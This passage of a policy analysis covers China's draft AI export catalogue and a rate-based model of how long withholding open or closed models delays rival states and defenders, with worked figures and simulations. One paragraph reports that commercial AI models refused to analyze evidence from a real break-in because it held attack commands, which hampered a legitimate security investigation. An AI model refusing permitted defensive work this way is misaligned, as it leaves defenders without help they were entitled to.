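American officials used the first threshold in their own rule in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs are at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that limit. The second condition would cover current models, because mixture-of-experts designs have many parameters for the computing they use. In October, ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. A developer could stay under the parameter limit by building a slightly smaller model, but a popular one might still qualify on volume of use. The three most-used models on OpenRouter that month were all Chinese.

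The draft would still allow open releases. It excludes technology that is already public, so Kimi K3 can continue to circulate freely. New open releases would qualify for automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Companies would not need a licence to sell access through an app or website, but installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would count as an export.

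The strictest provisions concern data and hacking. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a Beijing law firm, companies could not export models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category under Chinese law. The draft would also prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and require a licence for technology that helps find software flaws. It is unclear whether either provision would cover a general model with strong hacking skills, such as a successor to GLM-5.3.

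Together, these provisions closely resemble the tiers that Cheung and Wang described. For open releases above the thresholds, an automatic licence would work much like a duty to notify the government, which the American rule of 2025 did not impose. Officials in Beijing could also stop a particular release without writing a new law, by refusing to treat its licence as automatic. ChinaTalk suggests that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final version appears.

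Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, called the draft catalogue a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open models. The shift is still only potential. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 4 November, during the public consultation. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before they license a listed technology abroad, but it is uncertain whether publishing weights counts as licensing abroad. The consultation closed on 15 November. The catalogue was still a draft when the law firm wrote two days later, and Beijing does not appear to have issued a final version since.

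### What China would gain and lose by closing its models

Webster thinks fear of dissidents is unlikely to make Beijing stop the releases, since the authorities already watch Chinese cyberspace closely and the best models need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. He finds cyberattacks on Chinese targets a more plausible reason, because anyone can use GLM-5.3 against a Chinese bank as easily as against a Korean one, and a serious attack could quickly change officials' minds. ChinaTalk adds that Beijing could restrict models to gain leverage over other countries, a motive that has little to do with safety. In recent years Beijing has used its export list mainly for goods on which other countries depend, such as rare earths.

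Financial incentives could also push companies to close their models, but they would then need more chips to serve foreign customers. When a company publishes its weights, American and European hosts serve much of the foreign demand on their own chips. If Moonshot closed its models, it would have to serve those customers itself. It did not have enough chips to do that in July, and Washington's new rule on renting chips abroad would make it harder to get more.

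China would also give up much of what openness has brought it. Webster lists interest from investors and talented staff, a good reputation among foreign programmers, and pressure on the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, writes that the draft creates uncertainty for Indian businesses that rely on DeepSeek and Alibaba. A firm that doubts it will get the next upgrade has a reason to try Ergo or Nvidia's Nemotron instead.

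If Chinese developers stopped releasing model weights, the PLA would have the same models as before, but foreign governments would know less about them. CAISI could no longer run the weights itself, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. American officials would have to rely on hosted services and company claims to estimate how far China is behind, and they would have neither for a model built only for the PLA.

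## Estimating how long a restriction delays a rival

Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends partly on how long it delays a rival. Withholding an American model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro causes almost no delay, but withholding the strongest closed models probably delays China by four to eight months. A July 2026 preprint by Commey gives a simple formula for finding which routes to a substitute matter most, although nobody has measured its inputs.

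### Why the rates add

In this model, each route to a substitute succeeds at a random time, with a yearly rate λ. A rate of 2 means an average wait of six months, and a rate of 0.2 means five years. The chance that a route has still not succeeded after t years is e^(−λt).

A rival is still waiting only if every route has failed so far. When the routes are independent, the chance of that is the product of the separate chances:

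e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) × e^(−λ₃t) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)t)

Three routes therefore work like one route whose rate is their sum, which gives the delay formula:

expected wait in years = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)

The rates in this example are illustrative guesses. Suppose China could match a withheld American model by its own training at a rate of 1.0 per year, by distillation at 1.5 and by theft at 0.2. These rates sum to 2.7, so the expected wait is 1/2.7 years, or about 4.4 months. If American companies blocked distillation completely, the wait would be 1/1.2 years, or 10 months. If they prevented theft instead, the wait would be 4.8 months, only eleven days longer, because a slow route adds little to the total rate while faster ones remain open. If distillation were already blocked, preventing theft would add two months.

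The delay could differ widely from the average. At a total rate of 2.7 per year, China would have a 50% chance of getting a substitute within 3.1 months and a 7% chance of waiting more than a year.

A state that cannot train or distil a frontier model, as North Korea probably cannot, can get one only from a foreign release or by theft. Suppose a good enough foreign model is released on average every six months, a rate of 2.0 per year, and theft has a rate of 0.1 per year. The expected wait is then 1/2.1 years, or 5.7 months, which is not much longer than China's because Chinese developers release the models this state would use. If they stopped publishing, only theft would be left and the expected wait would be ten years.

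| Illustrative case | Yearly rates | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| China, all routes | Training 1.0, distillation 1.5, theft 0.2 | 4.4 months |
| China, no distillation | Training 1.0, theft 0.2 | 10 months |
| Weaker state | Foreign releases 2.0, theft 0.1 | 5.7 months |
| Weaker state, no foreign releases | Theft 0.1 | 10 years |

### Whether adversaries or defenders wait longer

A restriction also delays people who would use the model for defence, such as a hospital's security team. Commey compares the two groups by adding up the time each would have a substitute under a restriction, with later years counting for less:

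discounted years of access = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Here ρ is the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35, so something a year away counts about 30% less than the same thing today. The result rises with λ, so a restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. With immediate release, both groups would get 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years of access. Under a restriction, an adversary with a λ of 2.7 would still get 2.53, while defenders with a λ of 0.5, who wait two years on average, would get 1.68. The defenders would therefore lose more than three times as much access as the adversary.

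This result is about access, and a restriction can still be right even when the result holds. Small-time criminals may have almost no other way to get a comparable model, so releasing one would add nearly all of its ability to what they already have. Defenders also don't always need the weights. A hospital, for example, can usually buy access to a closed model.

Hosted access can fail when defenders need it most, though. Commey describes Hugging Face's investigation of a July 2026 break-in. Staff first sent the evidence to leading models through commercial services, but the models refused to analyze it because it contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much they slow an investigation.

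### When release beats control

Commey also derives a threshold rate above which release does more good than control, in a simplified version of the model where harms and benefits just add up. Let H be the yearly harm a hostile state could do with the model. Let G be the yearly value of everything else that changes with release, meaning the gains to defenders and other users minus criminal misuse and the cost of losing the ability to recall the weights. The threshold is then:

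threshold rate = ρ × (H/G − 1)

If H is 100 and G is 25, the threshold is 1.05, or an average wait of about 11 months. China's illustrative rate of 2.7 is well above that, so release would be better. If G is only 10, the threshold rises to 3.15, or an average wait of 3.8 months, and control would be better at the same Chinese rate. If G is zero or negative, control is better however fast the rival is, and if G is greater than H, release is always better.

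So a short delay doesn't settle the argument by itself. Officials would also have to estimate H and G, which seems hard to do with any precision.

### Withholding a model that China can already match

Commey finds that a hostile state no longer affects the calculation if it already has an adequate substitute. In that case, release is better when its yearly benefits, including help for defenders, exceed the yearly harm from extra criminal misuse plus the discounted loss from being unable to reverse the release.

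OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on biological-risk questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek and Moonshot had open-weight models that did about as well. As far as that test can measure, withholding gpt-oss-120b would have kept little of this knowledge from anyone.

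Commey's argument that control deprives defenders in this situation depends on where the state got its substitute. If it downloaded a public Chinese model, defenders can download the same one. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Zhipu's open models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of governments, banks and other organisations. Blocking a similar American model would have done Tenzai little harm, but it would do more harm to an American agency whose rules forbid Chinese models.

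The argument for releasing a model openly is stronger if the rival state stole its substitute or built it in secret, because defenders then have nothing comparable. But officials might not know about the theft, and releasing the model would also give it to every other state.

### Withholding the strongest closed model

Claude Mythos Preview, whose weights Anthropic kept closed, is the best test of the opposite case. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete browser exploits, 129 days later. It planned to publish the weights two weeks after that, 143 days (4.7 months) after Anthropic's announcement. Keeping Mythos Preview's weights closed therefore delayed a rival by up to 4.7 months on this one skill.

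The delay may have been shorter for a state willing to use a hosted model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's model as among the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing in 2023. A state hacker could have tried to get access to GPT-5.5 through a reseller, though OpenAI's safeguards would still have applied.

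In July, AISI warned that its measured lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump. GLM-5.3 repeated at least part of it the following month.

### What a few months are worth

A lead of four or five months matters much more if models improve greatly in that time than if progress is slow. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. That was about ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months older. A rival two months behind would have missed nearly all of that gain.

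A rival that matches one model is still behind if the leading company has built a better one in the meantime. By the time GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, Anthropic already had the stronger Mythos 5. Withholding each new model can therefore keep a rival several months behind indefinitely. This lead matters most in a contest between armed forces, where relative ability counts.

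A restriction may delay a weapon or an intelligence system by a different amount than it delays the model. In Commey's terms, parallel requirements take as long as the slowest one. If an army needs eight months to obtain chips and label data, and can do both while it waits 4.4 months for a model, the wait adds no delay. If it cannot begin that work without the model, it finishes after 12.4 months instead of eight. An army could often start with a weaker open model and replace it later, which would keep much of the wait from delaying its work.

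It is also unclear how much harm follows when the lead ends. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the worst fears, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. A state that used GLM-5.3 to find valuable security flaws would also have good reason to save them for later.

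### Whether defenders finish in time

A developer can give trusted defenders a model first and release it to everyone later. Defenders gain a real head start only if they finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders finish at rate μ and the developer never schedules a public release, the chance of that is:

μ / (μ + λ)

Commey assumes μ is 2.5, which corresponds to an average of 4.8 months. Landolt and colleagues use about 63 days as the average time to fix a software flaw, which would make μ about 5.8. The table combines these two values of μ with the two illustrative Chinese rates.

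| Average time defenders need | Adversary's expected wait | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 4.4 months | 48% |
| 4.8 months | 10 months | 68% |
| 63 days | 4.4 months | 68% |
| 63 days | 10 months | 83% |

Faster defence can therefore be as useful as a longer delay. In the first row, halving the time defenders need would raise their chance to 65%, almost as much as blocking distillation would. These percentages are for one typical defender, but a country has thousands of organisations, and many install updates slowly or not at all.

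A short head start achieves little at these speeds. Axios reports that Zhipu gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. If they needed 63 days on average, only about 20% would have finished in the two weeks before the planned release of the weights, even if no attacker had found a substitute.

Landolt and colleagues model the race in more detail. Defenders must find a flaw, write a fix, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw, or work it out from the published fix, and build an exploit. Each step succeeds with some probability per week, and a better model raises those probabilities. When both sides always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defenders' total losses. The attackers' route is shorter, so they start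 doing damage earlier, while users install fixes no faster than before.

Giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks before attackers, the best head start in the main calculation, lowers the frequency of attacks back to 0.27. Some head start is the best policy in 80% to 95% of simulated cases, depending on the model. Withholding a new model from both sides does worse because defenders then gain nothing from it.

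The 168-day figure depends too much on the simulation's assumptions to be taken literally. The best head start falls to 84 days if the simulation contains one flaw instead of two. The success rates come from five copies of GPT-5.1 playing security experts, and the cost of delay is assumed. Landolt and colleagues also leave out competition between developers, so attackers in the simulation cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. A 168-day head start from 7 April would have ended on 22 September, about 25 days after the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights.

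Still, both simulations support giving defenders early access to a dangerous model rather than locking it away. Mozilla's 271 repairs are better evidence than either simulation that some defenders can use that time well.

### What Commey's simulations add

Commey also ran a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the rates, the amount of criminal misuse and the benefits of access. For each combination, the program picked the best of four policies. The shares were:

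- 43.6% for immediate release with safeguards
- 31.3% for a head start for defenders, followed by release
- 18.3% for permanent controlled access
- 6.8% for release with minimal restrictions

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs and are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access comes out best 7.7% of the time with narrower ranges and 32.3% of the time with wider ones, close to safeguarded release at 33.4%. An analyst could therefore make controlled access look much stronger or weaker by changing the ranges, without any new evidence.

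The simulations are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access is the best option in 25.3% of cases in the quarter where adversaries find substitutes most slowly relative to defenders, and in 12.9% in the quarter where they find them fastest. The difference is larger when cases are grouped by the level of criminal misuse, with controlled access best in 2.5% of the lowest quarter and 38.2% of the highest. Debates about China may therefore give too much weight to how fast China catches up and too little to what everyone else would do with the model.

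Commey's main example also assumes that a sophisticated adversary needs 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, which seems too long for China in late 2026. The example favours a head start of 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum the program allowed, but Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation.

### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that the routes are independent, but China's share chips, engineers and base models. Distillation needs a good base model, so slower training would slow it too. If tighter chip controls halved both rates in the worked example, the total would fall from 2.7 to 1.45 and the wait would grow from 4.4 to 8.3 months. Treating distillation as separate from training understates how long chip controls can delay China.

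Constant rates are an even less realistic assumption. They imply that a route is as likely to succeed in the first week as in the fortieth, but a training project is more likely to finish later. If training always took exactly 12 months and distillation exactly 8, China would wait 8 months, ignoring theft, whereas adding the rates gives 4.8. Much of the formula's short wait comes from the chance that one route succeeds early.

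The measured lags of Chinese models, which range from 3.4 to 8 months, also seem to vary less than the formula implies. If rates were constant and the average wait were six months, only about 30% of waits would fall in that range. The comparison is rough because several measurements concern the same model, but it suggests that very short waits are less likely than the formula predicts.

Rates also change as methods improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that a given ability takes less computing power to reproduce each year, so large investors reach it first, then developers with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. The ten-year estimate for a weaker state without foreign releases is therefore probably far too high. The same improvements also let the leading developers build better models with their larger budgets, so the weaker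 state could reach the old level and still be just as far behind.

An estimate of delay has to specify the task, because a model can be good enough for one part of an attack and useless for another. The formula ignores this by treating a substitute as either good enough or useless. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws that a security company had planted in web applications, more than any of the five American closed models in the test. But the model built no complete exploits in Anthropic's Chrome tests. In a similar comparison from Zhipu, reported by eWeek, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but was far behind at exploiting them.

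Postponing a release also lets a developer decide later not to release the model, a benefit the delay formula leaves out. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would have developers suspend or postpone a release when a model crosses a danger threshold, and then test it again. If the danger becomes clear only after release, other people have to limit the damage. Commey counts irreversibility as a one-time loss when comparing policies, but assumes its size. A developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous has a reason to wait even when the expected delay to China is short.

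None of the rates comes from data on actual waits, and one good case is not enough to estimate a rate precisely. If waits follow the formula and GLM-5.3 took 143 days to match Mythos Preview, the 95% confidence interval for the average wait runs from under six weeks to more than fifteen years. Commey proposes recording four dates for each model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of its weights, and the point at which a particular group can use it effectively. The first three are usually public. Estimating a state's wait would also require the date it first had an adequate substitute, which may be secret.
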